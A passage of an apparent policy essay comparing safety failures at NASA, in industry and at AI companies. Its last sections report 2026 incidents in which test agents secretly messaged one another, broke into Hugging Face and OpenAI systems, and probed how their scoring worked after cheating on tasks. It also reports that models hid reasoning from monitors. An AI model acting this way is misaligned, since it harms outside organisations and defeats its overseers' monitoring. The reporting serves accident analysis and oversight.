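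He also found that NASA had relaxed its own rules. For the engines' turbine blades, it had started from a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that required two samples to run for twice the permitted time without failing, and counted a crack as a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA let blades run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest cracks. It also began to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. NASA could do this because it certified its own engines, whereas a maker of airliner engines would have needed the FAA's consent.

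The shuttle's software was much better. A separate group looked for faults in the software as a suspicious customer would, and everyone took any error the group found very seriously. Feynman saw none of the slipping standards there that he saw elsewhere, though managers had suggested cutting back the tests to save money. NASA could therefore be careful or careless, depending on whether it assigned someone to prove its engineers wrong.

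### Normalisation of deviance

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan gives a different explanation from the commission's. In her view, NASA's engineers and managers did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. Each time they saw damage, they studied it, decided the shuttle could tolerate it, and launched again. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, and damage that the design should never have allowed came to look ordinary. She calls this the normalisation of deviance.

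Vaughan adds two conditions that kept it going. Budgets and deadlines favoured launching over a long study of an ambiguous problem. Senior officials also relied on the project's own analyses, so each review tended to repeat the conclusion of the one below. She calls this "structural secrecy" because it happens without anyone having to hide anything. She thinks everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage but misjudged what it meant. The commission put more weight on managers who failed to pass information on. Both accounts can be true, because senior officials had heard about the erosion but not about the launch constraint or Thiokol's objections.

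### What had not changed by 2003

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Foam had struck shuttles before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for the military to photograph the wing, but managers decided against it. As before Challenger, managers expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger before they would act.

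The official inquiry into the Columbia accident concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. In a passage the Center for Public Integrity quotes, it called management practices "as much a cause of the accident as the foam". NASA had made many reforms after 1986, such as bringing astronauts into management and setting up a new safety office at headquarters. But it had not given that office direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, who were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. Vaughan adds that the White House and Congress undermined other reforms through budget cuts, which the 1986 commission had not treated as a cause.

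Vaughan worked on the inquiry's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, so the inquiry's agreement with her theory is not independent support for it. But the safety office's weakness is documented whether or not her theory is right.

Openness helped bring faults to light sooner. The Challenger commission published its findings less than five months after the accident, whereas the Soviet Union took years to admit the fault in Chernobyl's control rods. But the lessons of Challenger did not last, because nobody outside NASA had the job of grounding the shuttle if the agency forgot them. Normalisation of deviance could also happen at an AI company, where staff see models misbehave in small ways every week and usually release them without a disaster.

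### Apollo and two attempts at machine intelligence

A state project that ignores warnings is dangerous only if it can build something dangerous. NASA could build spacecraft, but two governments that tried to build intelligent machines in the 1980s fell well short.

| Programme | Public money | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (US, 1961–1972) | About $25 billion | Land people on the Moon by 1970 and bring them back | Six landings, the first in July 1969 |
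| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | Computers that reason from stored knowledge | Working prototypes that few people used |
| Strategic Computing (US, 1983–1993) | About $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military use | Useful research, but not the promised machines |
| Warp Speed (US, from 2020) | About $18 billion by late 2020 | Covid vaccines within months | Two authorised vaccines in seven months |

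Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak, most of them at private contractors. NASA compared several ways of reaching the Moon before it chose one in 1962. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test. Their capsule was full of pure oxygen, and they couldn't open the hatch in time. NASA then launched no crews for 21 months while it redesigned the capsule, although it was racing the Soviet Union. A state in a race can therefore stop after an accident, though NASA did so only after three deaths.

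Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project to take the lead in computing. Shapiro (1992) recalled in *Report* that the ministry also wanted prestige and hoped to refute accusations that Japan only exploited foreign ideas. The project employed around 100 young engineers, as Ishikawa (1993) reports in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, so it was far smaller than Apollo.

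The project settled on one approach at the start. Its statement of purpose, *Aim of the Project*, puts logical inference at the core of future computing, with logic programming as the core language. In logic programming, people write facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows. If told that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and given a rule defining a grandmother, it can conclude that Ann is Carl's grandmother. The engineers built special machines that could draw many such conclusions at once.

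The machines worked, but ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers needed specialised ones. The harder problem was that people could not write down enough rules to cover what a child knows about the world. Today's AI systems instead learn from enormous amounts of data, far more than the computers of 1982 could have processed.

Some experts still judged the project a success. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could guide the design of both machines and software. But he specialised in logic-based AI, so he was unlikely to question the choice of logic. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, most admired the planning, in which leading experts built a consensus on the future of computing and passed it to industry. That consensus may have been the project's main weakness, since it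 committed everyone to the same mistake.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began Strategic Computing partly in response to the Japanese project. It promised the army a self-driving vehicle, pilots an electronic assistant, and the navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. DARPA funded several kinds of computer and many lines of research, so it avoided Japan's reliance on a single method. But its plans depended heavily on hand-written rules, and each product needed advances in vision, reasoning and computer chips to arrive at the same time and work together. The self-driving vehicle could follow a road slowly, but it made errors when the light changed. In the late 1980s a new manager cut the AI research sharply.

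The programme's breadth had one surprising benefit. In the late 1980s researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, partly with DARPA's money, trained a small neural network to steer a van by showing it how a person drove. This was an early use of the technique behind today's frontier models, but it was a minor part of the programme.

Companies made similar mistakes. Several American firms sold specialised AI computers in the 1980s and collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Their failure cost investors money, while other firms pursued other ideas. Japan's computer makers also kept selling ordinary machines, so the ministry's mistake did limited damage. It would have done much more if the government had banned all other computer research, just as some proposals for a single AGI project would ban other AGI research.

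### Operation Warp Speed

The American government started Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get vaccines against Covid-19. It backed six vaccines from different companies, two for each of three technologies. The companies developed the vaccines, and the government paid for factories and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. It risked wasting that money so that companies could start production during the trials. Pfizer took no development money but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion.

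Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020. Two others got authorisation later, and two never did in the United States. The programme missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021 by a wide margin, but it produced working vaccines years faster than usual.

It also kept most of the checks that NASA lacked. Each of the main trials had tens of thousands of volunteers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, insisted on about two months of safety data after the last dose, over objections from the White House. In April 2021 it and the CDC recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six cases of a rare blood clot among nearly seven million people. The government had shielded the manufacturers from most lawsuits, so fear of being sued cannot explain this care.

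### Why some programmes worked

Apollo and Warp Speed had goals that anyone could check, and both started from science that was largely known. Engineers in 1961 understood how to reach orbit, and vaccine researchers in 2020 had spent years studying related viruses. But in the 1980s nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine, so neither money nor good management could have produced one on schedule.

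Competition between contractors also helped. Warp Speed paid rivals to develop vaccines at the same time, so it could succeed even if some failed, much as the Manhattan Project tried several ways of making bomb material. Apollo mostly made companies compete for a contract and then relied on the winner. Four famous programmes are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most.

A state AI project today would resemble the successes in that companies already know how to make AI systems more capable, and tests can measure much of the progress. It would resemble the failures in that nobody knows how to keep a system far more capable than people under control, and there is no agreed way to check whether it is. A state could therefore succeed in building such a system but fail to control it, which would be worse than failing to build it.

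### Incompetence cuts both ways

Sceptics of a government AI project often point to failures of government software, such as the US health insurance website, which enrolled six people on the day it opened in October 2013. Defenders reply that the Pentagon's research agency paid for the network that grew into the internet, and that a government can hire contractors if it can't match private salaries. Incompetence could also keep a project from ever building powerful AI, and so from losing control of it, although both sides usually assume that it makes a project more dangerous.

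The direct risk is the chance that a project builds dangerous AI, multiplied by the chance that the AI causes a disaster. Incompetence can lower the first probability and raise the second. The table uses invented figures and assumes that if the project fails, a rival takes its place and has a 15% chance of causing a disaster.

| State project | Builds dangerous AI | Disaster if it does | Direct risk | Total risk, with the rival |
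|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and careful | 80% | 10% | 8% | 11% |
| Slow and careless | 20% | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| Capable but careless | 80% | 30% | 24% | 27% |

The slow project does the least direct harm, but it is more dangerous than the careful project when the rival is taken into account. Its slowness would protect the public if it had no rival.

A government that started from nothing might well be slow, but one that took over the leading companies could probably build dangerous AI even if it managed the risks badly. NASA was in a similar position before the Challenger disaster. It had launched 24 successful shuttle missions in a row, although its managers underestimated the danger about a thousandfold.

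Even a slow project can do harm by frightening others. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation computers helped persuade the US government to spend a billion dollars on military AI, although the computers never threatened American industry.

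## Industrial disasters under private ownership

Private companies have carried on despite known dangers with motor fuel, a pesticide factory, an oil well and an airliner, much as NASA did when it kept flying shuttles with a fault it knew about. As with the state programmes, these cases show how things go wrong but not how often.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped fuel from igniting too early in car engines. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Alcohol also worked, but GM could patent only the use of the lead compound. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it.

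That October, fumes killed five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey and poisoned dozens more. Several cities banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales the next spring. The US Surgeon General gave a committee of experts about seven months to study the danger. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that years of exposure might cause disease and asked the government to keep investigating. The government never funded that research, and the industry paid for it instead.

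Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, dominated research on lead's health effects for the next four decades from an industry-funded university laboratory in Cincinnati. He argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as they naturally would, and the oil industry then stopped funding him.

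The US government began cutting the lead in petrol in the 1970s, after Ethyl sued to prevent it and lost. By about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 78%. Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans then living by a total of 824 million points. The makers never paid a sum comparable to that harm. Innospec, one of the last producers, paid about $40 million in 2010 after admitting, among other things, that it had bribed Indonesian and Iraqi officials to keep buying lead additives.

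Ethyl controlled the evidence for so long partly because the government left the research to the company. AI companies would have the same advantage if governments left the study of unreleased models to them.

### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a factory in Bhopal, India. Water had got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. The Indian government has since counted more than 5,000 deaths and half a million injuries, but campaigners put the death toll much higher.

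The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the Indian firm that ran the factory. The Indian government owned or controlled 22%, and thousands of private shareholders owned the rest. In 1982 Union Carbide's engineers inspected the factory and warned that it might release toxic material. But the factory was losing money, and its managers cut staff and maintenance. They had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool, and a tower for burning off escaping gas was out of use because a pipe needed replacing. A team of Indian government scientists also blamed the company for storing far more of the chemical than it needed.

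Union Carbide says an angry worker deliberately put the water in the tank. Even if he did, the company had left the tank without working protection.

Indian officials did little better than Union Carbide. After earlier leaks, the state's labour minister assured legislators that the factory was safe, and the state let people settle next to it. A 1985 law gave the Indian government the sole right to represent the victims in court. The government claimed more than $3 billion from Union Carbide but settled for $470 million, less than $900 for each injured person. In 2010 a court sentenced seven Indian former executives and staff to two years in prison for negligence, but Union Carbide's American chairman never stood trial.

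The government's shareholding did not make the factory safe, though nobody has shown that it made government inspectors lenient. Similarly, a small government stake in an AI company might not give the government control over the company's safety work.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 gas burst from an oil well that BP was closing temporarily in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and more than 200 million gallons of oil escaped, according to *Commission won't be last word on Gulf oil spill* (2011).

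The crew had pumped cement to the bottom of the well to keep out oil and gas. They then had to replace the heavy drilling mud, which also held the gas down, with lighter seawater. That was safe only if the cement had sealed the well. BP had technicians on standby to test the cement but sent them home. It also chose to remove the mud before adding another barrier. The presidential commission on the spill considered this an unnecessary and substantial risk, according to Claims Journal's *White House Oil Spill Report* (2011).

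The last check was a pressure test. The crew lowered the pressure inside the well to see whether it would rise again. It rose in the drill pipe, which meant that the seal was leaking, but the crew explained this away and accepted a reassuring reading from another pipe. No federal rule specified how to run the test or what counted as passing, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*.

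The commission listed nine risky decisions by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. Mother Jones (2011) reported that seven of them saved time, though the commission would not judge whether anyone had cut corners on purpose. A separate federal inquiry named BP's cost- and time-saving decisions as a contributing cause, according to The Journalist's Resource.

These savings were tiny compared with what BP stood to lose. The rig cost up to $1 million a day, so a half-day test would have cost about $500,000. BP later put its total bill at about $65 billion. Even considering only BP's own finances, the test was worth running if it had more than a 1 in 130,000 chance of preventing the blowout. BP could pay for the damage, so the theory of the judgment-proof company cannot explain the accident. The decision-makers apparently did not see how much danger they were in.

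The oil industry's safety record had encouraged this confidence. In KUNC's *Panel spreads blame for BP oil rig explosion* (2011), the head of the industry's trade association stressed that companies had drilled more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf without such an accident. But most of those wells were in shallower water, where drilling is easier.

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also collected the government's oil revenue, which gave it a reason to keep companies drilling. Its parent department had too few qualified inspectors, according to the Maclean's article *‘Bad management’ caused Gulf spill*. When BP asked to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well, the agency agreed within 90 minutes. After the spill, the government split up the agency to separate safety inspection from revenue collection.

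### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing did not want to spend years designing a new aircraft while its customers left, so it fitted new engines to the 737. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, and less than five months later another did in Ethiopia, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

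The new engines were larger and further forward, so they could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports on an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The investigation found that Boeing had strong reasons to play down the plane's MCAS software. The company wanted to promise airlines that 737 pilots could fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had offered Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without telling the officials responsible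 that it had made the software much more powerful. It also concealed from the FAA that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault, long enough to lose the aircraft.

The FAA lets Boeing employees certify much of a new design on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% reported undue pressure. This weakens the contrast with NASA, which certified its own shuttle engines, because an airliner maker also has some say over its own approval. But the FAA made mistakes of its own. After the first 737 MAX crash, its analysts estimated that without a correction the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

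The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but Indonesian investigators also criticized the design of MCAS, along with the airline's maintenance. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months, which cost Boeing billions. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Congress tightened the rules on certification. In January 2024, however, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place.

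Like Boeing, AI developers do much of their own safety testing while watching their rivals. They are less constrained than Boeing was, because most of their testers don't answer to a regulator, even nominally.

### Two nuclear plants and one tsunami

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami towards nuclear plants owned by two private utilities. Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) ran Fukushima Daiichi, and Tohoku Electric ran Onagawa. The plants had the same type of reactor and the same regulator, according to The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014). The figures below come from the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014).

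| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the epicentre | 80 km | 150 km |
| Height of the tsunami | 13 m | 13 m |
| Ground level at the reactors | 14.8 m | 10 m at units 1–4, 13 m at units 5–6 |
| Outside power lines that survived the earthquake | 1 of 5 | None |
| Result | All three reactors shut down safely | Three reactors melted down |

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs power for cooling. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami flooded backup generators, batteries and electrical panels, and three reactors melted down within 72 hours of losing power.

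Tohoku Electric planned Onagawa in the late 1960s, when historical records suggested a tsunami of only about 3 metres. In *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), two of the company's engineers, describe how the company asked nine outside and in-house specialists for advice. The specialists warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might produce a higher wave, and they supported building at about 15 metres. According to Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues*, a former executive insisted on the extra height.

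The company was also lucky. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the water stopped less than a metre below the main site. Some water still got into a basement through a water channel and disabled two generators.

Tepco designed Fukushima Daiichi for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 it raised the estimate to 5.7 metres and moved some pumps higher. In 2008 its engineers ran a trial calculation based on a government forecast that a great earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, and found that water could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The tsunami that struck the plant in 2011 reached about 15.5 metres.

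Tepco took no precautions in response to this result. It told the National Research Council's committee that there was no record of such an earthquake off Fukushima and that the method needed more study. Tepco and other utilities asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for a review that would take about three years. The committee found Tepco's inaction puzzling, because the company had quickly strengthened the plant after an earthquake elsewhere in 2007. A seawall would have cost tens of billions of yen, but Tepco could have sealed doorways or put spare equipment on higher ground. The committee accepted that such measures might not have prevented the accident.

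Japanese courts have also disagreed about Tepco's decision. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen ($90 billion), but a higher court overturned this in 2025 because it considered the tsunami unforeseeable, according to JURIST. That ruling concerned personal liability, however, and a careful operator can act on a warning that is too weak to establish liability in court.

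The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014) attributes the difference between the plants to the companies' safety cultures. That is plausible, but Tepco also owned Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres from Daiichi, where staff laid nearly 9 kilometres of temporary cable and saved all four reactors. Daini still had a working power line and was hit by a lower wave than Daiichi. Private ownership evidently allowed very different decisions, even within one company.

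### The regulator's ties to industry

The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the Fukushima accident, which reported in 2012, named regulatory capture as a root cause, meaning that the regulator had come to serve the industry it was supposed to supervise. The inquiry called the accident a "profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tepco. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The inquiry found that the agency and Tepco had both known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than ground level at Fukushima Daiichi could cut off all power to the plant, but the agency did not make Tepco act.

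Onagawa had the same captured regulator and survived, so capture alone did not cause the poor decisions at Fukushima, but it meant that nobody corrected them. Japan replaced the regulator with a more independent one in 2012. But in September 2026 two executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over falsified earthquake data, as Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) reported.

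Tepco has had to compensate Fukushima evacuees, while the courts have held that the state was not liable. In August 2026 another 176 evacuees settled with the company and dropped their claims against the government, according to nuclear-news' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that more than 22,600 people were still displaced that May. Tepco could not have paid for the disaster alone. The government rescued it in 2012 and took a majority of its voting shares, leaving taxpayers with much of the risk.

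### What private and state disasters share

| Feature | Private examples | State examples |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders had warned of the danger | Bhopal, Fukushima | Challenger, Chernobyl |
| Managers were in a hurry or short of money | Deepwater Horizon, 737 MAX | Challenger, wartime Hanford |
| The operator controlled the evidence | Leaded petrol, 737 MAX | Hanford, Sverdlovsk |
| The regulator was weak or had conflicting duties | Deepwater Horizon, Fukushima | Atomic Energy Commission, Chernobyl |

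None of these features is unique to private ownership. The main difference is the motive for hiding a danger. The companies were usually protecting sales, while the states were also protecting military secrets and their own authority. States can also classify test results, a power Boeing did not have when it misled the FAA.

The companies were also easier to correct than governments. Courts and legislators obtained their internal documents, victims sued them, and regulators changed the rules or took their products off the market. By contrast, people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests lost their lawsuit because the government was immune, and they were not compensated until Congress acted in 1990. Correction of private companies was still sometimes weak or slow. Union Carbide paid little, and Ethyl's customers breathed lead for half a century before the phase-out began.

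All these remedies came after the harm. They could still work after an AI accident on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but probably not after people had lost control of a very powerful system. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX less than five months after the first crash, but only because a second crash convinced them something was wrong with the aircraft.

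## What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have had accidents of their own, though none has done damage like that at Bhopal or in the Gulf of Mexico. In a fairly harmless one in April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged some of their bad ideas. A few of the company's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its test scores and user ratings were good. Customers complained, and the company withdrew it within days. The more serious accidents of 2026 happened during internal tests, where customers could not notice them.

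### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, AI systems that carry out a task on their own. Each agent had its own "sandbox", a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the other agents and the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

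*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models under control. About 1,200 agents found that they could leave messages for one another through a service OpenAI had provided for installing software. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, without permission. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers.

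The test's makers had unintentionally included impossible tasks, and most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had been given one. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found each answer. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

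The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Some agents refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. One hesitated because it considered Hugging Face outside its task, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

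This was a near miss rather than a botch, because the harm was limited and OpenAI could shut the agents down once it noticed them. But by then the agents had been out of its control for more than a week, and nobody had told them to attack anyone.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI published a technical report in August that includes several of its own mistakes. Together with The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it gives this sequence of events:

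| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using a message board but decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the software service and take it offline. The leaders of the response do not know about the message board |
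| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and says it has told the police, without knowing who is responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had three chances to prevent the attack. The decision of 27 June resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying with damaged O-rings.

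OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use. On many of its other projects, it was already running a system that monitors the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it did not run the system on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version it was using in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though by August the company knew what to look for. It had also left out the protections it gives its customers. When the models ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT, they tried to break into other systems less than a hundredth as often.

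OpenAI's training may have made its models behave worse, because it sometimes rewarded cheating. During one training run, agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and some earned rewards for it.

Neither report shows that the company was trying to save money or beat a rival when it made these mistakes. A government laboratory could have made all of them, and the CDC made similar ones before its 2014 anthrax accident.

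### How much the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's terms, whereas a crash investigator can usually demand documents from an airline. They spent six days in OpenAI's offices, and the company set the dates they could examine. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, the break-in at OpenAI itself, and the company's response. They could explain in detail why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

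OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also say that they worried a report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates air crashes.

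OpenAI went somewhat further in November. It would give four outside groups, including METR, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. One of the groups, Apollo Research, would look for signs of sabotage by the models. But Apollo could study only models and training periods that OpenAI had agreed to in advance, and OpenAI could still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

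### Other companies and other break-ins

Companies other than OpenAI also lost track of their agents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Meta also admitted that a model had hacked real systems before release, according to Axios. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and has called for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones.

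After its models reached real systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence that the models had harmful goals. This explanation was too generous to Anthropic, because although a badly configured test explains why the models could reach real systems, a well-behaved model would have stopped when it realised they were real. The AI blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company later retreated from the letter.

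By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. That is the number of cases people have to sort through to find the serious ones, not the number of successful attacks.

Some of the serious incidents involved governments. California sued OpenAI in November, and its complaint says that OpenAI's models got non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Australian incident concerned Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Australia is a US ally, but a similar delay would be dangerous if a company's agents had broken into a hostile government's systems.

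### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it had delayed Astra, its next flagship model. In September it stopped training its most capable models, its second pause since July according to *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). That month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

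Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks). It had also delayed the release of a powerful model called Mythos.

Two weeks later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Staff at AI companies backed a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

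These pauses were real sacrifices. OpenAI said its pause was significantly costly and delayed its research, and Anthropic gave up weeks of work. The pauses are also better evidence than any promise, because companies in a fierce race do not normally stop just for appearances. But they were short. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that by 19 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had released two new models. Within about two months, OpenAI had released a successor to the model it shelved.

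The company may have solved the problem in that time, but there is reason to doubt it. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt whether anyone can safely release their most advanced internal models. Axios' sources said some of these models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or of writing explanations that would satisfy a human reader. Reading that reasoning is one of the main safeguards OpenAI extended after July. If the models learn to disguise it, the safeguard will stop working just when the models become dangerous.

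### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in September 2023 to stop development if its models became too dangerous for its safety measures. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to the abilities of its models. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise and began publishing safety goals and grading itself against them.

techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes the reason that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, gave to Time magazine. He no longer thought it made sense to bind one company "if competitors are blazing ahead", since a careful company that stopped would not make the others any safer. His argument is sound as far as it goes, and models of racing support it. But the pledge was useful only if Anthropic kept it when a rival was ahead or close behind. A company with a comfortable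 lead can afford to pause without a pledge.

According to the blog, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The blog does not claim a causal link, and the dates alone could not prove one. OpenAI had given itself a similar way out in April 2025, when it was worth far less than it is now. It wrote in its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

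The two cases show that voluntary rules can do little when companies are racing each other. Each company made its caution depend on what its competitors did, and each competitor could set the same condition. A law that applied to all of them would not have this weakness, but it would need a government willing to enforce it.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, published grades that a panel of experts had given to eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. None got better than a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. The institute is not neutral, and part of each grade depends on what the company publishes about itself. The grades also did not predict which companies would report accidents. Anthropic and OpenAI had the best grades, but their break-ins got the most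 attention in 2026, perhaps because companies that publish more about their safety work also admit more.

### Investors and computing bills

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The prospectus that Anthropic had to publish beforehand shows unusually clearly the financial pressure on a frontier developer.

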